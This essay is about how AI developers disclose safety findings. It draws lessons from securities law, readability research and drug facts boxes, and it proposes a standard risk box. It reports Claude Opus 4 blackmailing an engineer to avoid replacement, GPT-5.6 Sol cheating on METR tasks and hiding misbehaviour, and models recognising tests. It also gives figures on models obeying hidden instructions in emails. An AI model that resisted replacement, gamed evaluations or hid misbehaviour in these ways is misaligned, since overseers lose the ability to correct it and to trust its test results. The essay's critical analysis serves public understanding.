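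True facts at the back of a document don't necessarily correct a misleading statement at the front. Under a Supreme Court decision summarized on Justia, such facts limit a company's liability only if they contradict the misleading statement obviously enough to neutralise it. If a developer writes on page 1 that its model "performed well in safety tests", a contradictory table on page 212 may not correct that impression.

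But the courts expect a lot of a reasonable shareholder. In *Werner*, managers had not said how much they would gain from a change to their share plan. Judge Rosenn excused them because shareholders could have looked up the number and value of the managers' shares in two old annual reports, subtracted, multiplied, and compared the result with the $66 million the managers were due to get. That may be a reasonable amount of work for an investor in a company about to be sold, but it is far too much for a nurse who wants to know whether a chatbot invents drug doses. A developer could therefore satisfy the doctrine and still fail in its duty to inform her.

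### What investors miss

Professional investors have more reason than almost anyone to read long documents carefully. *Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2018) studied whether they do, using American companies' annual and quarterly reports from 1995 to 2014, a period when the average annual report became about six times longer. Cohen and colleagues measured how much each report's wording had changed from the year before. They then calculated the return from buying shares in the companies whose reports had changed least and betting against those whose reports had changed most.

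The return was between 0.34% and 0.58% a month more than the usual explanations for share returns would predict, or up to 7% a year. For changes in the risk section alone, it was over 22% a year. Share prices barely moved when the companies filed the reports, but they did move months later, when the news came out some other way.

A small change in the wording of a company's report can matter. In its report for 2008, Baxter, a maker of medical products, warned of possible "additional charges" over its Colleague infusion pump. In the next report, filed in February 2010, it called the charges "substantial" and said they might include "significant asset impairments". The share price did not react. About two months later the New York Times reported that regulators were tightening the rules on such pumps, and then that Baxter was recalling its own. The shares fell more than 20% in the two weeks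 around these articles.

Investors more likely overlooked such changes than noticed them and thought them too vague to act on. Cohen and colleagues used download records from the SEC's website and found that the delayed effect was smaller when more investors had downloaded both the current report and the previous one, presumably to compare them. However, investors may have chosen to compare reports mainly when they already suspected something. Investors also took in changes more easily when companies pointed them out with phrases such as "compared to last year".

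The effect also remained when Cohen and colleagues controlled for report length, so shortening the reports would probably not have fixed the problem. Developers could help more by listing what has changed since the last system card. A buyer would then see at once that the model now misuses passwords more often.

Companies may also make bad news harder to read. *Annual Report Readability, Current Earnings, and Earnings Persistence* (Li, 2005) found that, among 55,719 annual reports, those from companies with lower earnings were longer and harder to read. The paper measured difficulty with the Fog Index, which adds the average number of words per sentence to the percentage of words with three or more syllables, then multiplies the total by 0.4. The result is roughly the years of schooling a reader needs. Scores from 12 to 14 are ideal, and text that scores 18 or more is considered unreadable.

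The invented system-card sentence about "out-of-scope credential use" has 20 words, six of them long (30%), so it scores (20 + 30) × 0.4 = 20. The first sentence of the letter to the hospital has 25 words, but only two are long, so it scores about 13. However, the index doesn't measure placement, so the developer could put the better sentence on page 212 without changing its score.

Li's evidence doesn't prove that managers write badly on purpose. The link between complicated reports and current earnings is small, and a bad year may take more explaining. He found a stronger link between them and profits that didn't last. Lo, Ramos and Rogo (2017) found in *Earnings management and annual report readability* that the companies most likely to have massaged their earnings to beat the previous year's also wrote more complex discussions of their results. A bad year can't explain this, because those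 companies were reporting an improvement.

### A procedure for reviewers

Someone reviewing a system card should decide what she is looking for before she opens it, or she will tend to adopt the developer's view of what is important. She could proceed like this:

1. List the *material facts*, those that could reasonably change a decision by the people the card is for. She won't know most of the answers yet, so she can write questions, such as whether the model uses passwords it was never given.
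2. Find each fact, and record where it is, how many pages come before it, and whether the summary states it. She should search for the words a reader would use. If "password" finds nothing because the developer wrote "credential", that is worth recording too.
3. Look for earlier statements that would reassure a reader who stopped there.
4. Compare the card with the previous one, then read it all the way through, adding any material facts she had not thought of.

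For a hospital that wants a model to read staff email, her notes on an invented 300-page card might look like this:

| Material fact | Where it appears | Pages before it | In the summary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model misused passwords in 3.5% of test runs with safeguards off | Page 212, under "Agentic evaluations" | 211 | No |
| Nobody has measured the rate with safeguards on | Nowhere, but a reader could infer it from pages 40 and 212 | None to count | No |
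| Hidden text in an email can redirect the model | Page 61, under its own heading | 60 | Yes, without the rate |
| The previous model resisted hidden text better | A table on page 63 | 62 | No |

A sentence in the summary with a link to page 212 would fix the password entry. The missing measurement is worse because the developer would have to run more tests to supply it.

### Did Anthropic bury the blackmail finding?

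In one set of tests, Anthropic had Claude Opus 4 act as an assistant at a fictional company. Emails implied that another model would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. The testers also told the model to consider how its actions would affect its goals in the long term. It often threatened to reveal the affair, and made this threat in 84% of runs even when the emails said that its replacement shared its values.

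Anthropic published the blackmail finding on 22 May 2025, in a system card section headed "Opportunistic blackmail". Three days later Willison quoted it and noted that the model's attempts at self-preservation had already made a few headlines. In February 2026, the advocacy organisation ControlAI posted a clip of Daisy McGregor, Anthropic's UK policy chief, speaking at a conference. She said that a model facing shutdown "could blackmail the engineer", and when the host asked whether it had also been "ready to kill someone", she said yes. In the self-published essay *When AI Blackmail Goes Viral*, Green reports that the clip had 3.7 million views and argues that Anthropic had buried the finding.

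I don't think it had, at least in the legal sense. Green complains that the finding arrived in the "footnotes" of the card, but it had its own numbered section with a heading that anyone could understand, and people outside the company were discussing it within days. (A summary that reassured readers and left out the blackmail would change this verdict.)

The card's wording is easier to criticise. Anthropic also wrote that such extreme actions were "rare and difficult to elicit" in the final model, which seems to conflict with the 84% figure. Both statements can be true, because the testers designed the scenario to leave the model little choice except blackmail or accepting its replacement. But each statement on its own gives a very different impression of the model, so they should appear side by side.

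Green also says that a carmaker with a dangerous airbag would write to every owner. But somebody who uses Claude for recipes already gets too many notices and could do little with the blackmail finding. A company that lets Claude read and send staff email could respond by restricting its access. Anthropic later advised against using current models "in roles with minimal human oversight and access to sensitive information", and sending that advice directly to such companies would have been worthwhile.

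Far more people probably learned about the blackmail from the clip than from the card, but the clip was less accurate. It left out that the model preferred milder methods, such as emailing pleas to the people in charge, and that the testers had deliberately ruled these out. The reaction suggests that few people had taken in the finding the year before, not that Anthropic had hidden it.

Public alarm is also a poor guide to which facts are material. The same card reports results for attacks in which someone hides instructions in a pop-up or other text that the model reads. Claude Opus 4 resisted 89% of these attacks with safeguards on and 71% with them off. The older Claude 3.7 Sonnet resisted slightly more than 71% without safeguards. A hospital connecting the model to its email would probably find these figures more useful than the blackmail rate.

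### A rule that doesn't punish length or candour

A serious objection to criticising long cards is that developers may respond by publishing shorter ones that leave out more. Green notes that OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without any safety report, saying it was not a frontier model, and a reviewer who only counted pages would find no fault with that. Li also warns that a report's length partly reflects how much the company has disclosed.

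The SEC's rules are a better model than a page limit. In Rule 421, the SEC (2014) lets companies arrange a prospectus, the document that describes an investment to buyers, in any order that doesn't obscure the required information. The whole prospectus must be clear, but the rules are strictest for the covers, the summary and the section on risks, which companies must write in plain English, with short sentences, everyday words, the active voice, and no legal jargon or multiple negatives. When it proposed these requirements, the SEC said that companies in its pilot programmes had shown that documents could be more readable "without sacrificing substantive business and financial information". The SEC was judging its own pilot, but this is at least some evidence that companies don't have to omit information to be clear.

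Another SEC rule deals with length. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Largest Companies View AI as a Risk Multiplier* (2024), the SEC changed its requirements in 2020 because companies' discussions of risk had become increasingly long and generic. Under the text reproduced by FindLaw, a discussion of more than 15 pages needs a summary of at most two pages near the front, and risks that could apply to any company go at the end. The rule doesn't limit the discussion's length. A company with 16 pages could avoid the summary by deleting a risk, so it would be better to require a summary from every company.

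A rule for system cards could require developers to state each material fact in one place, under a plainly worded heading and with the test conditions beside it, and to mention it in a summary at the front. Developers could then add any amount of technical detail. Reviewers should treat leaving out a known material fact as worse than putting it in the wrong place. They should not mark a developer down for alarming findings, so a developer that reports that its model misused passwords in 3.5% of runs should be rated higher than one that never ran the test.

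Reviewers will still miss some omissions, because they can't list every fact that a developer knows. They would catch a few by comparing rival developers' cards. If three developers report how often their models misuse passwords and a fourth doesn't, a reviewer can ask the fourth whether it checked.

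## Wording inconclusive and negative findings for non-experts

A hospital manager can find the right sentence in a system card and still misread it, especially when the developer's tests gave no clear answer. Researchers often describe very different results in similar words. A developer could write "we found no evidence that the model misuses passwords" after ten thousand careful test runs or after one afternoon's work, and it would be true either way.

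### Five results that sound alike

A *negative finding* means that testers looked for a danger and did not find it. An *inconclusive finding* means that a test could not settle whether the danger is present. Inconclusive findings come about in different ways, and a reader should respond differently to each. Here are some invented sentences that a developer could send to a hospital:

| Result | Sentence for a non-expert |
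|---|---|
| Danger found | "In 28 of 800 test runs, the model used passwords without permission." |
| Danger looked for and not found | "In 100 test runs, the model never used a password without permission. If it does so less than about 3 times in 100, we could easily have missed it." |
| Danger not ruled out | "The model did so well on our early hacking tests that it may be able to break into a hospital's network. Until we know, we are taking the precautions we would take if it could." |
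| Test unable to decide | "We tried to find out whether the model would misuse passwords, but it often noticed that it was in a test. Please don't count this result for or against the model." |
| Scale too short to measure | "The model solved every hacking problem we gave it. It can do at least this much, but our problems were too easy to show how much more it can do." |

A developer that cannot rule out a danger usually has some reason to suspect it, so a manager reading its report should become more worried. If the test was merely inconclusive, she has learned nothing about the danger and should keep her earlier opinion.

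High scores on a test can also lead to inconclusive findings. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) reports that the model solved nearly every problem in Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, when it had 30 attempts at each. Anthropic concluded that its existing tests could no longer track progress in hacking. It judged that the model was still below the next danger thresholds for biological weapons and automated AI research, but warned that "confidently ruling out these thresholds is becoming increasingly difficult". This was partly because the model did so well on the tests designed to rule them out.

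### What ten clean runs show

Suppose a developer runs a test ten times and the model never misuses a password. If the model's true rate of misuse is *p*, the chance of ten clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)^10. To find the 95% upper bound on the rate, we look for the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^10 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

A model that misused passwords 26% of the time would therefore still pass about one such test in twenty. The same calculation for 100 clean runs gives an upper bound of about 3%. (For large numbers of runs, a good shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of runs.)

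After ten clean runs, "no evidence of danger" is true but misleading, because readers will probably take it as evidence of safety. Ten runs are unlikely to reveal a problem unless it is very common. A model that misused passwords in one run in ten would pass the test 35% of the time, and a hospital that gave it 1,000 jobs could expect about 100 misuses. A better wording is: "The model did not misuse a password in ten test runs, but ten runs are too few to learn much from. Even if it misuses passwords one time in five, we could have missed it."

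The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent and resemble real use. If all ten runs repeat the same task, the developer has mostly learned about that task. Anthropic's automated tests of Claude Opus 4.6 covered around 100,000 queries, but these came from only about 750 starting scenarios. If a behaviour never appeared in 750 independent scenarios, the upper bound would be about 0.4%, compared with 0.003% for 100,000 independent queries. According to the card, a low score is no strong guarantee, and the tests will certainly miss some very rare failures.

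### Beginners in a biology laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners do the kind of laboratory work needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence. For eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked without guidance on tasks such as growing cells and assembling DNA. About half, chosen at random, could use only the internet. The others could also use leading AI models without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

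The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). People with AI were 0.79 times as likely to finish, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters to AI more than doubling it.

Hong and colleagues expected about 19% of people to finish without AI and 40% with it. Because so few finished, they calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They nevertheless conclude in their summary that the models "did not substantially increase novice completion" of complex procedures. A lay reader would probably think the trial had ruled out a substantial increase, but its main measure did not rule one out.

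They later fitted a statistical model that combined the results of all five tasks in the trial. It estimates that AI makes a beginner 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. (The upper ends of the two intervals match by coincidence.) People with AI also did better at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. A fair account for non-experts might be:

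> Researchers gave 153 beginners eight weeks to try laboratory work similar to making a virus. Hardly anyone finished, with or without AI, so the trial cannot show whether AI helps people finish. AI probably helped a little with individual tasks. The trial used AI models from mid-2025, and newer ones may help more.

"AI doesn't help amateurs make viruses" would mislead because the test was too weak to support that conclusion. "AI makes amateurs 40% more likely to make a virus" would be just as misleading, because the 1.42 estimate is for one typical task, comes from an analysis the researchers added afterwards, and has an interval that includes the possibility of no effect. The beginners also had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials or combine the tasks into a complete project. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

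### A test that the model cheated on

In June 2026 METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate depended on what METR did with these attempts:

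| Cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | None given; beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* compares them to a bathroom scale that shows 130 pounds when you are barefoot and over 3,000 when you put on boots. METR's tests worked much better on an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, whose time horizon METR estimated at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes.

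A non-expert could be told:

> METR could not measure how long a task this model can handle, because the answer depended on how it counted the model's cheating. Based on other evidence, including scores OpenAI supplied, METR does not think the model is far ahead of its rivals. Because the model cheats, its work should be checked.

Any one of the three figures would mislead on its own. The range "between 11 and 270 hours" would also mislead, because it sounds like a measurement with a margin of error. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that a time horizon doesn't measure running time, but readers may also think that the model can run unattended for 270 hours.

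METR failed to measure the model's ability, but it found that the model cheated and reports that the model also concealed misbehaviour. Calling the whole evaluation "inconclusive" would leave out these findings, which are what a hospital most needs to know.

### A test that the model recognised

Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026. In preliminary tests it found no "egregious misalignment", which roughly means the model seriously working against the people it is supposed to serve. But the model often remarked that it might be in a test. Apollo thought it would learn little without substantial further experiments, which would have taken a long time to develop, so it gave no formal assessment. In a summary in the system card, Apollo and Anthropic jointly wrote that the tests shouldn't count as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

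A non-expert needs to know only a little of this:

> Apollo Research could not tell whether this model behaves well outside tests, because the model often said that it thought it was in one. Apollo's work is no reason to trust the model more or less.

"Outside experts tested the model and found no serious misbehaviour" would be true, but readers could take it as support that Apollo declined to give. "The model hid its real intentions from its testers" would overstate the findings, since Apollo had no evidence that the model was hiding anything.

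Just before Apollo's summary, the card reports a negative finding in very similar words. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found "no instances of research sabotage" in three working days of tests. Unlike Apollo, the institute was willing to report this as a result, but it cautioned that it had tried only a few scenarios and that the model might sabotage research extremely rarely or behave differently when it recognised a test.

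Another of the Institute's figures could easily give people false reassurance. Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned being in a test in only 2.3% of interactions, compared with about 11% for two earlier models. But when the Institute showed it two conversations and asked which was a test, it was right 80% of the time, compared with 62% and 72% for the earlier models. A summary that gave only the first figure would suggest that the problem was going away, even though the newer model was better at recognising tests. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, which means that tests could miss dangerous abilities.

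### How readers respond to uncertainty

Developers might worry that people will stop trusting them if they admit to inconclusive or negative findings. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments, with 4,249 people, on whether communicating uncertainty affects trust. Some participants read a plain figure, such as the number of unemployed people in Britain. Others also saw a range around it, or a sentence saying that there was some uncertainty and the true figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

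Ranges slightly reduced trust in the figure, by 0.15 standard deviations, while the vague sentence reduced it by 0.55. Ranges had almost no effect on trust in the people who produced the figure, but the vague sentence reduced that trust by 0.21. In another experiment, with 1,531 readers of the BBC News website, adding a range to the unemployment rate had no significant effect on either kind of trust.

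*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reported similar results from 10,519 people in 12 countries. Participants read that about 17% of people aged 70 to 80 who caught COVID-19 needed hospital care. Adding the range (10% to 34%) lowered trust in the figure by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, and adding a vague statement that the figure was uncertain lowered it by 0.26. Being open about uncertainty never increased trust in these experiments, so developers shouldn't expect to gain trust by disclosing it.

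As van der Bles and colleagues point out, it is reasonable to trust a figure less after learning that it is uncertain. A developer should want readers to have less confidence in ten clean test runs than in a thousand.

A range may not be enough to show readers how uncertain a finding is. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of the range, people did not see the figure as significantly more or less certain. A reader might therefore respond in the same way to "between 0% and 26%" and "between 0% and 3%" unless the developer also explains that the first test was too small to be very informative. Single words are even less effective, since adding "estimated" or "around" did not make people see a figure as more uncertain.

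Readers can also misunderstand words for probabilities. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses "very likely" to mean a probability of at least 90%. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* summarises work by David Budescu and colleagues on how people understand the IPCC's terms. People's interpretations often didn't match the IPCC's definitions, and giving them the definitions helped only slightly. They tended to underestimate high probabilities and overestimate low ones.

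Official scales also define the same words differently. "Likely" means 66% to 100% for the IPCC but 60% to 90% for NATO, according to a table in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) uses the US intelligence scale, on which "very unlikely" means 5% to 20%. A developer that adopted this scale could describe a 10% chance of a catastrophe as very unlikely. If a developer has a numerical estimate, it should print the number next to the word.

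### Alarm and apathy

Some people may still find frank statements of uncertainty frightening or confusing. Van der Bles and colleagues found no significant effect on people's mood, but they asked about topics such as unemployment and the number of tigers in India. A warning that an AI model might help someone make a virus could be more upsetting. Averages also hide differences between people's reactions. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* cites research in which 25% to 49% of participants saw ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, but 8% to 20% saw them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. In small focus groups about breast cancer screening, a confidence interval confused less-educated women and reduced their trust in the information.

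This is a reason to explain a range in ordinary words and try the explanation out on readers, but a poor reason to hide the uncertainty. A developer that calls a model safe to avoid frightening anyone makes the same mistake as the Brooklyn researchers who avoided the word "cancer". The developer will also have more trouble calming people if a later test reveals the danger.

Apathy seems the more serious worry, though these experiments did not measure it. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. If "we cannot rule out" appears with every new model, people may start to read it as a routine disclaimer. Developers can make this less likely by explaining what raised their concern, what they changed as a result, and when they expect to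 know more.

### What "cannot rule out" conveyed about Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the "Critical" level for hacking. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI based the announcement on expert assessments and preliminary tests from the previous few days. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

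On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra did meet the threshold. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether it can turn known software flaws into working attacks. This is another case where a test can't measure ability above its maximum score. OpenAI was also concerned that the model might have seen the test material before, so it built a new test from 20 more recent flaws. In separate expert-led assessments, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

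In August, "cannot rule out" expressed a serious suspicion, and OpenAI was acting on it. Someone who took the phrase to mean "there is no proof of danger, so carry on" would have missed this. But the phrase did not yet mean that Astra was Critical. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) called the August statement "a designation", although OpenAI did not designate the model Critical until September, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported.

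It would be a mistake to conclude from Astra that "cannot rule out" usually means "yes". The phrase fits a 5% chance as well as a 95% chance, and one case can't show how often the suspicion turns out to be right. OpenAI could have been clearer in August by writing something like this:

> In early tests, Astra was so good at hacking that it may be able to break into well-protected systems without human help. We have not finished testing it. In the meantime, we have paused any work on it that does not meet our stricter security rules.

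If OpenAI's experts already thought in August that Astra was more likely than not to be Critical, they should have added that too, with a rough percentage.

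## Summarizing risks in a standard format

Clear wording does little to help a hospital choose between two models if each developer reports different things in a different order. Patients choosing between drugs have the same problem, and the best-tested solution is the drug facts box, a one-page summary of how well a drug works and what harm it does.

### The drug facts box

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes its reviews of the trials behind each drug it approves. *The Drug Facts Box* (Schwartz and Woloshin, 2013) describes these reviews as practically inaccessible because they usually run to hundreds of pages and are badly organized. Drug advertisements are widespread in the United States, but only 13% of the magazine advertisements the two researchers studied gave any figures on benefits. Advertisements that give figures can also mislead. One claimed that Lipitor "cuts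 the risk of stroke by nearly half". This was accurate, but the risk over four years fell from 2.8% to 1.5%, or 13 fewer strokes among 1,000 people.

Schwartz and Woloshin's box takes its figures from the FDA's reviews. Each row is an outcome, and two columns show how often it happened to people who took the drug and to people who took a placebo. WFDD reports that in the box for Lunesta, a sleeping pill, people on the drug took 30 minutes to fall asleep and people on a placebo took 45. A reader can easily see that people on the drug fell asleep 15 minutes sooner and decide whether that is worth the side effects.

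Benefits and harms appear in the same table so readers can weigh them. In two six-week trials of Abilify as an addition to an antidepressant, an extra 11% of patients improved substantially compared with placebo, while an extra 21% developed akathisia, a severe restlessness. The company's advertisement gave no figure for the benefit and listed akathisia alongside headaches and nausea.

Schwartz and Woloshin tested the box in two randomized trials, published with a colleague in 2009. In the first, 231 adults saw advertisements for two heartburn drugs, one of which clearly worked better. The drugs' names were invented, but the data were real. Of the 109 people whose advertisements included boxes, 68% chose the better drug, compared with 31% of the 122 who got the standard text. According to Dartmouth Medicine, 70% of the box group and 8% of the standard-text group recognized it as "a lot more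 effective". The second trial compared the same formats among 219 adults, using two preventive drugs, a statin and clopidogrel. HealthDay's *Ads Featuring 'Drug Facts Box' Help Educate Consumers* summarizes the trials as evidence that boxes may improve people's knowledge and judgment of benefits and side effects.

Two later trials, with 2,944 people each, tested details of the design. One found that percentages alone worked at least as well as percentages combined with frequencies such as "3 in 100". The other added short explanations of what researchers did not know. Among people who read that a drug that lowers cholesterol may not prevent heart attacks, 71% chose a drug shown to prevent heart attacks over one that had only lowered cholesterol, compared with 59% of the others. A similar explanation about new drugs raised the share choosing an older, equally effective drug from 34% to 53%.

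Most of this evidence comes from the inventors of the box, who declared in 2013 that they had founded and held shares in a company, Informulary. *Efficacy of Three Numerical Presentation Formats on Lay People's Comprehension* notes that a guideline on health information could include only two small trials of fact boxes and made no clear recommendation, although both trials were favourable. In the 2009 trials, participants also chose between drugs only on paper, and one drug was better by design. These trials are good evidence that most people can read such a table, but weaker evidence that it would change what they do at a pharmacy.

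### What American regulators did with it

Congress and an FDA advisory committee asked the agency to consider using the boxes. The FDA replied that it needed another three to five years to study the evidence.

On 30 May 2023, the FDA proposed a rule on written information for patients (Al-Faruque, 2023, *FDA proposes long-awaited patient medication information rule*). According to the FDA's *Medication Guides*, drug companies would have to write a one-page document called Patient Medication Information, in a standard format, for drugs that patients use outside hospital. The rule is not yet final. In September 2025, the FDA's regulatory agenda listed it under "long-term actions", while nutrition labels for the front of food packages had reached the final stage.

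In the meantime, pharmacies hand out the older Medication Guides with some drugs. In *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System*, Wang, Davis and colleagues (2026), including Woloshin, point out that these guides concentrate on harms and often omit benefits by design. The guide for Abilify still lists side effects without saying how common they are. The FDA has had the figures for the box all along, so a lack of data can't explain the delay. AI developers have less excuse for waiting, since they can publish a summary without anyone's approval.

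### Model cards and their successors

AI researchers have proposed standard formats of their own. In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues introduced the model card, with fixed sections such as "Intended Use" and "Ethical Considerations". Developers on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, widely adopted it.

Developers have filled in model cards unevenly. In *Model Cards Revisited*, Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025) drew up 43 ethical requirements from 26 guidelines and other documents, then checked ten model cards against them. All ten described the quality of the model's training or evaluation. Six assessed the risks of using the model, and measures to protect privacy or security rarely appeared. The sample is small, and half of the cards came from a list that earlier studies had praised, so typical cards may be worse. However, a card that met all 43 requirements would be very long.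 Puhlfürß and colleagues acknowledge that designers of these formats have to trade detail against simplicity, because developers are more likely to adopt a simple format.

Frontier developers' system cards don't share a structure. In *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues at the software company Red Hat warn that this will confuse organizations trying to compare products. They propose giving each known safety flaw an identification number, as security researchers already do with software flaws. A hospital could then check whether the developer had fixed a particular flaw in a later version.

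The **Impact Assessment Card** is closer to the drug facts box, because its designers tested it on readers. This single page lists an AI system's purpose, benefits and risks, the measures against those risks, the data the system uses, and how to report a problem. Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025), in *Impact Assessment Card*, compared the card with a full report in a study of 235 people: 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts, and 105 members of the public chosen to match the American population by age, sex and race.

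Each participant used the card for one imaginary system and the report for another. One system let supermarket customers pay by face recognition, and the other read number plates in a car park. Participants wrote an email supporting or opposing each system. Two of the researchers scored the emails from 1 to 5 without knowing which document the writer had used.

| Group | Average score with report | Average score with card | Average time with report | Average time with card |
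|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 2.17 | 3.53 | 7 min 40 s | 6 min 5 s |
| Compliance experts | 2.31 | 3.59 | 9 min 55 s | 7 min 24 s |
| Public | 1.91 | 2.92 | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s |

Members of the public wrote better emails with the card than experts did with the report, and in less time. However, emails scored higher for mentioning risks, data, benefits and mitigations, which are also the card's headings, so a participant could score well by following the headings without understanding much of the card. Some participants also found the card too simple for a complicated decision, and Bogucka and colleagues say it shouldn't replace the full report. They cite earlier research in which non-experts understood a short model card better than a long one but trusted the AI slightly less after reading it.

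**Evaluation Cards** cover many more models, but nobody has yet tested them as thoroughly on readers. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combines about 102,000 published test results for 5,816 models into records with a common structure. Researchers can view the technical settings of each test, while other readers get a summary of what the test measures, its main caveat and whom it is intended for. If a developer left out its prompting settings, the summary says in plain words that nobody has documented how the model was prompted. Of the results, 96.5% lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test.

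Reuel and colleagues acknowledge their cards' limits. A high completeness score means that someone filled in the fields, but the test itself may still be poor. The cards rely on organizations to say truthfully whether they are independent of the developer. The cards also flag a disagreement whenever two organizations' scores differ by more than 5%, without allowing for chance. If two organizations ran the same 100-question test in the same way on a model with an even chance of getting each question right, their scores would differ by more than five points about 44% of the time. Policy experts who saw the cards liked them, but systematic tests of whether people can use them are still to come.

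### A box for a frontier model

A developer could use the layout of the drug facts box to summarize a model's risks for the hospital that wants it to draw up ward rosters. All the figures below are invented. The network test imitates the simulated attacks that the UK AI Security Institute uses to test models.

| In tests, how often did the model... | New model | Previous model |
|---|---|---|
| draw up a ward roster without mistakes? | 83 of 100 rosters | 61 of 100 rosters |
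| use passwords without permission, with safeguards off? | 28 of 800 runs | 8 of 800 runs |
| use passwords without permission, with safeguards on? | Not tested | Not tested |
| obey instructions hidden in an email? | 14 of 200 emails | 6 of 200 emails |
| complete all 32 steps of an attack on a simulated company network? | 3 of 10 attempts (true rate could be 7% to 65%) | 0 of 10 attempts (true rate could be as high as 26%) |
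| break into a network whose staff were watching for intruders? | Not tested | Not tested |

*The new model came out on 2 March. Problems that testers missed may appear once more people use it. This box expires when we change the model or its safeguards.*

The rows describe events because a score on a hacking benchmark, like a cholesterol reading, is at best a predictor of the outcome that matters. "Obeyed instructions hidden in an email" also needs less explanation than "prompt-injection robustness". The first row is a benefit because a manager who saw only the other five might reasonably conclude that she should never buy a model.

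The second column shows the previous model because the hospital may already be using it. In this example, the manager can see that upgrading would give her better rosters but more trouble with passwords. With a single column, she could not tell whether 28 misuses in 800 runs was normal.

Schwartz and Woloshin dropped frequencies in favour of percentages, but the box still uses frequencies. Bogucka and colleagues cite evidence that "3 out of 10" is easier than "30%" for people who are less comfortable with numbers. Percentages would also hide how much the tests differ in size. "30%" and "3.5%" would look equally reliable, although the first comes from ten attempts and the second from 800 runs.

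Ten attempts are too few to estimate a rate precisely, so the network row gives ranges. The comparison with the previous model is also uncertain. If the two models were equally capable and completed three of the twenty attempts between them, the new model would account for all three about one time in ten by chance. The manager should treat the row as a reason for concern, but not as proof that the new model is better at hacking.

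The untested items have their own rows because people tend to leave them out of summaries. Wang and colleagues cite a finding that FDA labels for new cancer drugs reported fewer than half of the uncertainties that the agency's reviewers had considered important. A row marked "Not tested" is also awkward for the developer, which may encourage it to run the test. The table should include only untested items that could change the reader's decision, because it can't list everything nobody has tested.

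The box has no overall grade. The Impact Assessment Card shows a system's risk level under European law, from minimal to unacceptable, and a similar label would make this box quicker to read. But the hospital has much more reason to worry about passwords than a bakery that uses the model to write menus, so a single grade would mislead at least one of them.

### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

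Unlike a placebo, which shows what would have happened without the drug, the previous model doesn't show what would have happened without AI. The hospital's staff might misuse passwords too, and the box has no figures for them. Comparing each model only with its predecessor can also hide a steady decline. If every release misused passwords one and a half times as often as the last, no single box would look alarming, but a rate of 1% would reach about 7.6% after five releases. A developer could reveal the decline by adding a third column for a fixed older model.

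Medicine also has outcomes that everybody recognizes, such as heart attacks and deaths, but Wang and colleagues report that many new drugs are approved on the basis of laboratory measurements or scans. They also report that the share of approvals supported by at least two main trials fell from over 80% in the late 1990s to about half by 2015–2017. AI developers have much less agreement to build on. Reuel and colleagues found 181 cases in which several organizations had reported a result on the same measure for the same model, and in 94 of them the results differed by more than 5%. Two developers could therefore fill in the password row honestly and still have counted different things.

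A drug also stays the same after its trials. Abilify tablets still contain the molecule that was tested, so the Abilify box can stay accurate for years. An AI developer can change a model's safeguards overnight and often replaces the model within months. Without the expiry line, the hospital could rely on a careful summary of a product it no longer uses.

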